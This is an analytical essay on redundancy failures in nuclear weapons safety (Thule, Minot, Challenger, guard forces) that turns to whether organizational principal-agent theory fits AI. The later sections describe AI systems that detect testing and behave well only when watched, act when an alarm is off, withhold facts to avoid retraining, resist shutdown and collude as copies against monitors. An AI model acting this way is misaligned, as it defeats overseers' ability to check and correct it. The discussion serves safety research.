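In the 1960s, a radar at Thule Air Base in Greenland covered a route that Soviet missiles would take to North America. If contact with the radar was lost, commanders in the United States could not tell whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications link had failed. From 1961, Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling above the base so its crew could look down and report. The Aviationist's *On This Day in 1968 A B-52 Crashed in Greenland* (2014) calls the mission "Hard Head". The bomber was also on airborne alert, so it carried four hydrogen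 bombs.

On January 21, 1968, cushions that a crew member had stowed on a heating vent caught fire aboard a nuclear-armed bomber. The captain headed for Thule to make an emergency landing, but smoke filled the cockpit and the crew bailed out over the base. One man died. The bomber flew on without a crew, turned around and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion.

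Geoff Forden's Arms Control Wonk article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), which borrows Sagan's title, argues that a crash into the base itself might have led the United States to respond to a nuclear attack that had not happened. The radar and the backup aircraft monitoring it would have gone silent together, as they would have in a real strike. The two were less independent than they looked, because a crew in trouble over northern Greenland would naturally head for the runway at Thule, bringing the aircraft and its bombs toward the radar it was watching.

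Retaliation would still have been unlikely. Officers had waited out the false report of a missile heading for Tampa in 1962, and their successors would probably have looked for other signs of attack before acting. But the flights, which were meant to prevent a false alarm, created a new way for one to happen.

Strategic Air Command may also have wanted a source of warning it controlled. The North American Air Defense Command was responsible for detecting an attack, but the bomber's crew worked for Strategic Air Command. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan lists "power, size, autonomy" among the things a military command tries to protect. In 1966, Defense Secretary McNamara proposed cutting the airborne alert, because the warning radars were working and missiles could do the bombers' job. Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs objected, and the two sides settled on four bombers a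 day. According to Sagan, Strategic Air Command kept assigning one of the four to Thule without telling civilian officials, who in its view had no "need to know".

This does not prove a selfish motive. Strategic Air Command could have lost its bombers on the ground if a warning came late, so it had a sound military reason to want its own observers. Whatever the motive, the secrecy kept the civilians who were weighing the drawbacks of airborne alert from considering the particular danger of flying armed bombers above a warning radar.

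### What a second checker adds

Suppose an inspector misses 10 percent of faults. If a second inspector is equally good and the two make their mistakes independently, only 10 percent of that 10 percent, or 1 percent of all faults, will get past both.

Full independence is rare. In the presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, NASA engineer Jones (2025) estimates that common-cause failures typically make up a tenth of all failures. If that holds for the inspectors, both miss 1 percent of faults because of a shared cause, and each misses another 9 percent independently. Together they miss 0.01 + 0.09², or about 1.8 percent. Adding more inspectors cannot bring this below 1 percent.

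Mutual reliance can do more damage. If each inspector becomes careless because the other is there, and each one's miss rate rises to *r*, together they miss *r*² of the faults. Once *r* is above about 32 percent, the pair misses more faults than one careful inspector, who misses 10 percent. If a tenth of their misses also share a cause, the threshold falls to about 30 percent.

| Assumption | One checker misses | Two jointly miss | Three jointly miss |
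|---|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A tenth of misses share a cause | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Half of misses share a cause | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Independent, but each misses 50% when others are checking | 10% | 25% | 12.5% |

The calculation does not require the checkers to be human, so it also covers an AI reviewer that approves work without examining it.

Interests can determine which row applies. Inspectors who all answer to a commander who resents bad news share a reason to overlook the same faults, even if they never speak to one another. Jones recommends building backups from different technologies and buying them from different manufacturers. For people, the closest equivalent is having different employers. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's inspectors were independent of the Air Force in this way after the Minot flight, but this achieved little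 because the official ratings did not reflect their judgment.

Some backups create new dangers. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan imagines a jet on which 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines, for instance by starting a fire. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing and the jet can fly on any one of them, the chance of a crash is 1 percent with one engine, about 0.8 percent with two, and 1.2 percent with three. Sagan reports that Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more. The Thule bomber posed a similar danger, because it could have knocked out the radar as well as failing to report on it. Adding guards can also increase the danger, because each new guard is another person who might help an attacker.

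### Relying on a colleague

Engineers developed the theory of redundancy for mechanical parts, which Sagan describes as "unaware of each other's existence". People know they have a backup, and this changes how much their own care seems to matter.

Suppose an inspector can save time with a quick look that misses 50 percent of faults instead of 10 percent. If she works alone, the quick look lets another forty faults in every hundred get through. If a careful colleague checks the same items, he will catch thirty-six of those forty, so her haste seems to let only four more through. Even someone who cares a great deal about safety might decide that her time is better used elsewhere. But if her colleague reasons the same way, together they will miss 25 percent of the faults.

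An inspector who knew that her colleague was rushing would have a reason to be careful again, because her quick look would then let through another twenty faults in every hundred. Inspectors should therefore shirk less when they can see one another's work and care about the result. Shirking is more dangerous when each assumes that the other is being thorough, or when both mainly want to avoid blame, since they can share the blame for anything they miss.

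If each of the four groups at Minot had independently missed such an error 10 percent of the time, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times. The groups may have relied on one another, but a shared belief that the missiles carried no warheads could by itself have made all four miss the error. These two explanations are hard to tell apart afterward. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Its switches were apparently installed upside down, even though more than 100 people took part in reviews. He offers no evidence that any reviewer took less care because of the others, and they could all have missed the error for the same technical reason.

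Norman adds that the most dedicated workers often bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. They do this because finishing on time brings a definite benefit and the chance of an accident seems remote. A manager who responds to shirking by adding another tedious check may therefore lose the cooperation of the hardest-working people.

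### Taking more risk behind a backup

Sagan's main example of overcompensation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if hot gas burned through the first. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could make the first ring slow to seal. Four senior Thiokol managers initially favored a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

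Two other explanations are better known. The presidential commission that investigated the accident emphasized pressure to launch on schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat dangerous flaws as acceptable and that the managers were following its rules. Sagan thought that neither explained why the managers did not ask for more time that night. Their belief in the backup helps explain it, and one manager later recalled concluding that "the secondary O-ring would seat". However, the managers gave these accounts after seven people had died, when they had an obvious interest in showing they had relied on a safety device. The explanations are also compatible, since a manager under pressure to launch would have welcomed a reason to think that launching was safe.

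Overcompensation has to be large to cancel the benefit of a good backup. If a second inspector cuts the share of missed faults from 10 percent to 1.8 percent, an organization would have to run more than five times as many equally hazardous operations to miss as many faults as it did with one inspector. A smaller increase could do as much harm if the new operations were more dangerous, or if the backup was much weaker than everyone believed, as it was on Challenger.

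### Whether more guards would help

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance. He warned that a plant in a hurry to add guards may make the existing ones work longer hours, shorten background checks and training, or hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that some American nuclear power plants had done all of these things after 2001. But he thought Sagan's argument showed only that officials should plan the size of a guard force carefully, not that more guards would fail to help, which Sagan had not claimed.

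Larger guard forces also have advantages. Some guards told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. It would also have enough people to apply the two-person rule to critical jobs. Against three attackers, one traitor could be disastrous in a force of five guards but probably not in a force of twenty.

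Bunn showed how much Sagan's conclusion depended on his assumption about how quickly guards become less effective as more are added. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition would lower effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

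| Number of guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | More than 99% |

Nobody had published data that could show which column was closest to the truth. Bunn noted that many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people do not expect effectiveness to fall sharply once a site has more than a few guards. This is evidence against the first column, but it gives little reason to prefer either of the other two.

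Apostolakis (2004) made the more basic objection in *Redundancy and nuclear security* that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security. One guard usually cannot defeat an armed group alone, so a second guard is not a spare the way a second engine is. This is a good objection to calculations about fighting off an attack, including those in the table. It matters less for noticing an intruder or a faulty seal, which one person can do alone.

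*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two of them, common-mode failure and shirking. An earlier conference version of the paper describes the model, which began with eight guards at a site that needed ten. Managers hired more guards whenever they thought security was too low. With no other complications, this brought security up to the desired level.

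He then modeled common-mode failure as infiltration. Managers could properly supervise only ten guards, and the share of infiltrators rose from 0.05 percent with ten guards to 1 percent with twelve. Infiltrators strengthened the attackers, so security fell and managers kept hiring guards until the budget ran out, without ever reaching the desired level of security.

In the model, shirking alone wasted money but did not make the system backfire. Twelve guards did the work of about eight, and eighteen did the work of ten. The system's not backfiring depends on the assumption that effort levels off at 55 percent however many guards there are, whereas in Sagan's illustration it falls to zero. Shirking did make infiltration worse, because managers hired more guards to make up for the lost work.

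Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either. Managers opened more risky facilities when they felt secure and cut back when they did not, which reduced the effects of infiltration for a time. In longer runs, managers kept expanding until infiltration could cause the system to fail, and starting with weaker attackers only delayed this.

In the simulation, security reached the desired level when supervision expanded along with the guard force. This remedy is sensible, but it follows almost inevitably from the model's assumption that infiltration rises steeply when supervision falls behind. Another assumption was that the supervisors had no interests of their own.

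Bunn wanted evidence from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold, in which both sides use equipment similar to laser tag gear. He recommended that outsiders design the exercises, because guard forces would be unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own members shirk. The exercises could show whether twenty guards fight better than ten. But Bunn recognized that they would reveal much less about shirking, because guards know when a test is under way and are likely to be more alert than on an ordinary night.

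## The case that organizations are the closest precedent for AI with its own goals

Testing an AI system can be as unreliable as testing guards who know that a mock attack is under way. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) cites evidence that some AI systems try to work out whether they are being tested and adjust their behavior accordingly. A missile crew can also do this, unlike a mechanical part such as a valve.

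Theories of nuclear safety could apply both to AI companies and to the AI systems they build. The companies are organizations, so the theories apply to them literally. An AI system is a component that a company builds and uses, and comparing it to a self-interested military unit is an analogy that needs a separate defense. A company with honest staff and good safety practices might still train a system whose goals conflict with the company's.

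### The companies that build AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI companies. It relies mainly on Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger launch as the result of a gradual acceptance of danger, and credits Sagan with showing how political pressure and bureaucratic interests compound the problem.

Barkett and colleagues argue that competition makes safety work look like delay, and eventually the people urging caution have to prove that a release is dangerous. Each uneventful release then seems to confirm that the previous decision was sound. Safety researchers and product managers work in separate teams, so a warning may never reach the person who decides whether to release. The companies also write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. Barkett and colleagues compare this to the certification of the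 Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and a congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had overruled their own engineers.

The armed services likewise draft the safety rules for their own nuclear weapons and inspect their own units. But Barkett and colleagues think a company can drift toward disaster without anyone acting selfishly. Their explanation fits the skipped checks at Minot better than the altered evidence at Malmstrom. They recommend safety teams that can stop a release without being overruled by managers who want to ship it, anonymous incident reporting, and outside evaluators whose access and funding do not depend on the developer. These measures would also help if some people were hiding problems on purpose.

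Barkett and colleagues concede that they cannot prove AI companies are drifting, because a company that rewrites its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitive events, which would point to drift, but they have not yet run this test. Their three historical cases, Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, are all disasters, so they cannot show how often companies under the same pressures avoid disaster.

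Interests inside a company also affect what happens when an AI system misbehaves. Someone has to notice the behavior, recognize it as a problem and report it. A tester whose finding would delay a release has a reason to prefer an innocent explanation. Boeing's representatives had a similar reason when they blamed pilots for the earlier 737 crashes.

### A part that works against the design

In Perrow's purest cases, everyone tries to be safe and small failures combine by chance. The relief valve at Three Mile Island would have stuck whether or not anyone was watching it. Perrow's mechanism does not cover a part that behaves well only when it is watched.

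The difference can be large. If an alarm is out of order one day in a hundred, and a component independently fails one day in a hundred, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But suppose the component is an AI system that has a goal the alarm would frustrate and can tell when the alarm is off. If it acts on that goal every day the alarm is off, the two failures will coincide once in a hundred days, a hundred times as often. The system will also seem perfectly reliable in any test that engineers run with the alarm on.

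Sagan's account includes parts with their own interests, including whoever altered the evidence at Malmstrom in 1962 and the command that concealed its Thule flights. In both cases, the people responsible for oversight lacked information they needed because someone below them had changed or withheld it. An engineer who thinks of a misaligned AI system as an unreliable part will add a backup, but one who thinks of it as a unit with its own interests will also ask whether the backup shares those interests and whether anyone can independently check the system's reports.

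Perrow's theory may still explain where an unwanted goal comes from. Training combines enormous amounts of data with a scoring rule and a process that developers only partly understand, so a harmful goal could result from an unforeseen interaction among them. His theory is less useful for predicting what a system with such a goal would do.

### How the concepts correspond

Barkett and colleagues cite Sagan on the behavior of organizations, not of AI systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compare AI systems with human agents, as Rauba and colleagues do, but their examples are employees, contractors and company executives. None of them compares AI systems with units in a nuclear command, so making that comparison requires combining their work with Sagan's.

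| In a nuclear command | In an AI system | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial interest, such as a service's budget or autonomy | A learned goal | Behavior serves something the principal did not ask for |
| Goal displacement, such as the pursuit of perfect test scores | Pursuit of a training measure instead of its purpose | The measure improves while the real work may not |
| A hidden near-miss | A deceptive report | Overseers cannot correct a problem they do not know about |
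| Delegation to officers who must interpret orders | An incomplete instruction | Nobody can specify the right action for every case |

#### Interests and learned goals

A military service usually seeks a larger budget because money helps it do its job, but it may keep seeking one even when the money would do more good elsewhere. An AI system could develop a goal in a similar way, if a tendency that helped it score well in training kept shaping its behavior after that tendency was no longer useful to anyone. In both cases, a conflict can arise without anyone intending it.

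In 2025, Kolt found "only limited (though growing) evidence" that AI agents pursued their own interests. A year later, Rauba and colleagues considered the evidence extensive, although much of what they cite comes from simulations, including some in which models received information about plans to replace them. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) objects that people have their own values, whereas developers program the values of an AI system.

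Motives are hard to establish for both AI agents and nuclear weapons organizations. Kolt points out that harm caused by AI agents is often due to incompetence. Historians of nuclear weapons also struggle to tell a commander who hid a problem from one who never understood it. One useful clue is whether the errors depend on oversight, because a system that cannot do a task should fail at about the same rate whether or not anyone is checking. Incompetence is therefore a poor explanation for errors that appear mainly when nobody is checking.

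#### Measures and their purposes

Developers often train an AI system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the agent earns for every action in every possible situation, and would align the agent's incentives perfectly with the principal's aims. In practice, nobody can write one, because people fail to think of everything, extra detail takes effort, and some of what they want is too hard to describe or verify. They may also leave gaps on purpose, to fill once they know more. Designers of reward functions leave gaps for much the same reasons, so faulty reward functions are normal and not just a sign of poor engineering.

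Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw a practical lesson from research on agents with several tasks. If only one task is easy to measure, a strong reward for it will draw effort away from the others, and the principal may do better with a weaker reward. The Air Force did something like this when it made its launch officers' tests pass/fail. An AI developer could similarly avoid training a system to maximize a measure that captures only part of what matters.

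An AI system may also pursue a measure further than an officer would. Kolt quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system will often set variables its designers left out of the objective to extreme values. The system can defeat the measure's purpose without understanding that it is doing so, as Merton's officials did when they refused Balchen citizenship.

#### Reports to a supervisor

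Rauba and colleagues describe an increasingly common arrangement in which one AI system divides a task among several others and combines their answers. The supervising system sees the answers but little of the work behind them. Each subordinate has read different material, and the supervisor can read only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody can yet reliably read a system's intentions from its internal calculations, and a system's explanation of its answer may not match how it reached that answer. For a human supervisor, checking everything could also take longer than doing the task.

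Economists distinguish two ways an agent can exploit such ignorance. In moral hazard, the agent hides what it does after getting the job. In adverse selection, it hides what kind of agent it is in order to get the job. Rauba and colleagues think these terms cover the two main forms of what AI researchers call scheming. A system that secretly works against its instructions now is a case of moral hazard, and one that behaves well until people trust it with more power is a case of adverse selection. Nuclear commands defend against hidden actions with inspections and the two-person rule, and against hidden character by screening people who work near weapons.

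An AI system could also have a reason to hide information even if it had done nothing wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot that predicts its designer will rewrite its reward function if the designer learns some fact. The robot may withhold the fact to keep its current function. Strategic Air Command may have had a similar reason to keep quiet about the Thule flights, since McNamara wanted to cut the airborne alert.

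Closer control can also discourage an agent from gathering information. In an economic model that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss, an agent puts less effort into this if the principal knows enough to overrule it. A principal can therefore sometimes get a better-informed agent by staying ignorant, but this is a poor choice when the agent might be disloyal. They also suggest a way to identify trustworthy systems. If human intervention would be worse for a misaligned system than for an aligned one, a system's willingness to ask for help would be evidence of its alignment. Similarly, a commander who invites outside inspectors gives some evidence that the base has little to hide, unless the inspection is easy to stage.

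#### Instructions with gaps

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not say what the agent may sell, how it may advertise, or when it should ask permission. Under the common law of agency, a human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, given what the principal wants, and would sometimes have to ask. Kolt cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that an agent can use delegated power for more purposes than the agent is allowed to. The officers at Malmstrom had access to missiles so that they could launch them when ordered, and the same access let them try to remove the need for an order.

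People usually fill gaps in their instructions with common sense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot will knock the vase over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, because they would expect blame, a lost job or shame if they broke it. Human contracts contain many such implied terms, which come from law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way to predict what a community would consider wrong.

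Nuclear history suggests that an agent can understand an implied term and still disregard it when it conflicts with something the agent wants more. Strategic Air Command's planners surely understood why a president might want an option that spared Soviet cities, yet they assigned many weapons to the suburbs.

Gaps also multiply when agents delegate. Kolt notes that AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create other agents to help with a task. He asks whether those agents should report only to AutoGPT or also to the person who gave the original instruction. Military organizations face the same question when a crew's immediate commander would rather keep a problem within the unit.

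### How much a disloyal agent can cost

The organizational precedent can also be reassuring. American officers mostly obeyed civilians during the Cold War, even when they disagreed, and companies prosper without perfectly loyal managers. The economist Robin Hanson made this argument more generally in a blog post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which responded to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that people would gradually lose control to systems that pursued easily measured goals, and that some systems would come to seek influence. His examples of influence-seekers included "corrupt bureaucrats" and companies obsessed with growth.

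Hanson replied that economists had studied disloyal agents for decades and had found nothing like the catastrophe Christiano described. Agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, because their principals do not see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that the principal's losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If more capable agents produce twice as much and the losses also double, the principal is still better off. He listed conditions that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden information, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate, but he did not include greater intelligence. He wrote that economists usually assume agents are perfectly rational and still find "limited and modest agency rents and failures".

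Rauba and colleagues use a simple example to show how modest the losses can be. A mine owner cannot see how hard a miner works. The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds a good deposit and $500 otherwise. His chance of finding one is two in three if he works hard and one in three if he shirks. Without a bonus he shirks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for success is just enough to make him work hard, which raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

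Hard work raises the miner's chance of earning the $100 bonus by about 33 percentage points, so the bonus is just enough if he would need about $33 to make the effort worthwhile. An owner who could see him working would need to pay only that much and could expect a profit of about $1,467. Being unable to see the miner's effort therefore costs the owner about $33, or 2 percent of the profit.

However, the miner can only work hard or shirk. If he could also run off with the gold, stealing a $2,000 find would gain him $1,900 more than collecting his bonus. The owner would then need a heavy penalty and a good chance of catching him. The loss in the example is small partly because the miner can't steal.

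Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* Hanson had doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen would be worse off with more capable advisers. Armstrong answered with real child rulers who were deposed. Richard III deposed Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and Edward was probably then killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal. Hanson's conclusion would then apply to AI only if institutions or rivals could detect and punish abuses by powerful systems. Armstrong argued that people could not count on this, though he did not claim it was impossible.

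A reader objected that Armstrong had picked his examples because they ended badly. Testing whether a large gap in ability makes betrayal more likely would require comparing how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers. The criticism is fair if the examples are taken as evidence of how often betrayal happens, but Armstrong needed only a few cases to show that losses can be total. Another reader observed that Christiano's fear did not depend on the average AI system, since one dangerous system might be enough. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, later concluded that the economic findings do not transfer easily to AI, partly because the models rarely consider agents more intelligent than their principals.

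The American nuclear record lies somewhere between Hanson's firms and Armstrong's monarchs. Strong institutions did not prevent concealment, cheating or years of delay in taking unsafe weapons off alert, but none of these led to a nuclear explosion. When the bomber caught fire at Grand Forks, the possible loss was unrelated to the value of the bomber's work that day, so Hanson's rule that losses grow with output is a poor guide to this kind of risk.

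If Armstrong is right, the danger from a disloyal AI system depends heavily on the people who oversee it. Barkett and colleagues describe outside oversight of AI as embryonic, because most of the expertise needed to evaluate advanced systems is inside the companies that build them. The people best placed to catch a disloyal system therefore work for a company that may lose money if it is caught.

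## The case that the organizational precedent misleads

A military unit and an AI system can both pursue goals that the people in charge did not choose, but they differ in ways that could make the nuclear record a poor guide. Some of these differences suggest that AI systems will be easier to manage than an air force, and others that they will be much harder.

### Where the goals come from

If developers could choose a system's goals precisely, the nuclear precedent would be too alarming, because they could remove a parochial interest as a design fault. An officer joins the Air Force with personal goals, such as a good career and a secure family, and the service has to work around them. A developer starts with a system that has no goals and trains it, so in principle the developer could give it only the goals its users would approve of. Lawyers used to assume that computers had no interests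 of their own. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin, who wrote in 2000 that outside science fiction a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own".

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) develops an economic theory of AI agents whose preferences the designer does not know. Developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it in complicated ways, and the resulting goals are often unclear even to them.

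This uncertainty itself adds to the human's expected loss, which in most of the theory's examples is the square of the error. Suppose a system always aims 0.3 too high. A designer who knows this can add a reward that exactly cancels the bias, leaving no loss. If the system is instead equally likely to aim 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low, its average bias is zero, but any fixed correction would make one of the two cases worse, and the expected loss can't fall below 0.09. The Air Force was more like the first system, because Peurifoy, the Sandia engineer, knew which costs it would object to and could plan around its interests. The nuclear record may therefore be too reassuring about systems whose biases are uncertain.

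Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, add that AI agents have no human upbringing and did not go through the evolution that shaped people's social behavior. They conclude that a group of AI agents cannot simply copy the structure of a human organization. They still recommend adapting the practices of high-reliability organizations, for instance by having specialized agents look for small failures in other agents' work.

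Still, organizations also shape their members' goals, though less thoroughly than training shapes an AI system's. Recruits learn in the Air Force to want more money for bombers, as sailors on the carriers learned to care about their shipmates' safety. Goal displacement depends even less on the goals people bring with them, since launch officers chased perfect scores because their commanders rewarded those scores. The different origin of an AI system's goals therefore weakens the comparison with parochial interest more than the comparison with goal displacement.

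### What each side stands to lose

The people who hid the Malmstrom violation in 1962 presumably did not want a nuclear war, which would probably have killed them and their families. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a similar limit on companies. Tobacco companies have done great harm, but they consist entirely of people, who "might balk" at a plan that would kill everyone, including themselves. An AI system might have no such reason to hold back.

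*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem, in which an agent's losses stop when its task ends but the human's continue. In its example, an AI assistant expects a dissatisfied user to leave. Nothing after that matters to the assistant, but the user may have to live with the consequences of a bad answer.

Suppose such an assistant has 10 points left to lose. It can take a risk that has a 50% chance of gaining 20 points and a 50% chance of doing 100 points of damage and ending the task. On average, the assistant gains 5 points, because it can't lose more than 10, while the user loses 40.

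If a shared fear of nuclear war helps explain why American commands did better than Sagan thought anyone should have expected, their record makes agents without that fear look safer than they are. This matters mainly for the "never" half of the always/never dilemma, because a lock or a two-person rule is much easier to maintain when almost everyone it restrains also wants it to work.

However, shared stakes did little to prevent accidents. Nobody wanted a bomb to explode in North Carolina, and the officials who put off replacing unsafe warheads would have been horrified by a detonation. Sagan's theory doesn't depend on anyone wanting a disaster, so most of it survives this objection. An AI system that depends on people to run its computers would also have something to lose from a catastrophe, at least until it no longer needed them.

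### Rewards and punishments

Feaver's condition for obedience assumes an agent who dislikes being punished. Kolt points out that AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so a fine, a prison sentence or a public scandal may not deter them. Developers could try to make them value such things, but a system that cared about its own money might put it ahead of the user's interests, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

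Companies are also restrained by the self-interest of the people inside them. Yudkowsky imagines a company that has a rival's chief executive killed. The company might profit, but the people who took the greatest legal risks would receive only part of the benefit, so they would have good reason to refuse. An AI system that does the work itself has no employees who might refuse.

A developer, unlike a commander, can change an agent's goals directly through more training. Bergemann and his co-authors also note that an AI system's rewards can be as large as the designer likes without using up anything scarce, as a bonus or a promotion would. In one of their models, several agents report on one another, and the designer scores the reports for accuracy. If the agents' beliefs about one another differ enough, the designer can obtain any behavior by making the rewards large enough to outweigh whatever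 the agents privately want. The economists offer this as a theoretical benchmark rather than a design.

If rewards worked this well in practice, the nuclear precedent would exaggerate the risk of shirking. But training can only reward behavior that someone can observe and score. Retraining may also act as a punishment for a system that already has a goal, giving it the same reason to hide information as the robot that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagined. Nuclear history can't show what an AI system would find unpleasant, but it does suggest that overseers learn less when people suffer for being honest.

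### Copies of the same model

Requiring three officers to agree was a useful safeguard on Vasili Arkhipov's submarine in 1962, because officers with similar training can still disagree. Three copies of one AI model with the same information would be more likely to agree, even when they were wrong.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much copies add. They had copies of a small language model bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors, which would be 0 if they were unrelated and 1 if they were identical, was about 0.70. With *N* agents and a correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

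*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand are worth about the same, because the number can't exceed 1/*ρ*. In the experiment, markets of five to forty copies were no more accurate than a single copy. The correlation seems to come partly from training that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. In one comparison of a model before and after this training, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80.

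Using different models helped only somewhat, because the correlation between different small models was about 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

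People would show some of this correlation too, since a hard question is hard for everyone. But the correlation matters a great deal for safeguards that rely on a second opinion. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Correlation between the checkers' errors | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
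| 0, fully independent | 1% |
| 0.40, as Begin and colleagues found between different models | 4.6% |
| 0.70, as they found between copies | 7.3% |
| 1, identical errors | 10% |

A second copy would therefore catch only about a quarter of the faults the first one missed. These correlations come from small models answering general questions, so they might be quite different in a real inspection task. Even so, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a system built from several companies' models may be less diverse than the number of companies suggests.

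Studies of nuclear weapons safety rightly treat common-mode failure, in which redundant safeguards fail together from a shared cause, as a danger. But experience with human crews is too reassuring a guide to safeguards made of copies of one AI system, because the copies may share goals as well as errors. Two officers who want to break the rules have to find each other first, and each risks being reported. Yudkowsky expects copies of a very advanced system to cooperate perfectly without that difficulty.

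Copying also helps the overseer. Engineers who find a fault in one copy know that the others have it and can correct them all together, whereas the Air Force had to question launch officers at several bases and rely on their honesty. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Human crews are not fully independent either, as the four groups that missed the warheads at Minot showed.

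### Agents more capable than their overseers

Nuclear commanders know less than their crews about daily work, but they are not less intelligent. Carlier and Davidson searched the economics literature and consulted specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers that model agents who reason better than their principals. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. The research behind Hanson's expectation of modest losses from disloyal agents therefore mostly leaves out the smarter agents people worry about.

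Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in a model's assumptions about the task, or about what the agent knows, can produce a very different result, so a finding about sales staff may not apply to an AI system. They did not think economics could give a general estimate of the losses disloyal AI agents would cause.

Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take. Carlier and Davidson cite an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that does this but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. No economic model could have predicted this, because an economist has to list the possible actions before calculating which one the agent will choose. An economist could add a disastrous action that the principal doesn't know about, but then the disaster would follow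 almost directly from the assumption.

A reader replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that economists would have modeled this more often if their existing models had failed to explain real cases. The nuclear record does include unaware principals, such as the leaders in Washington who did not know in 1962 that officers at Malmstrom could launch their missiles independently. But any missile engineer could have explained the danger to them. A system that was better at engineering than its designers might get around a lock in a way that none of them could have foreseen.

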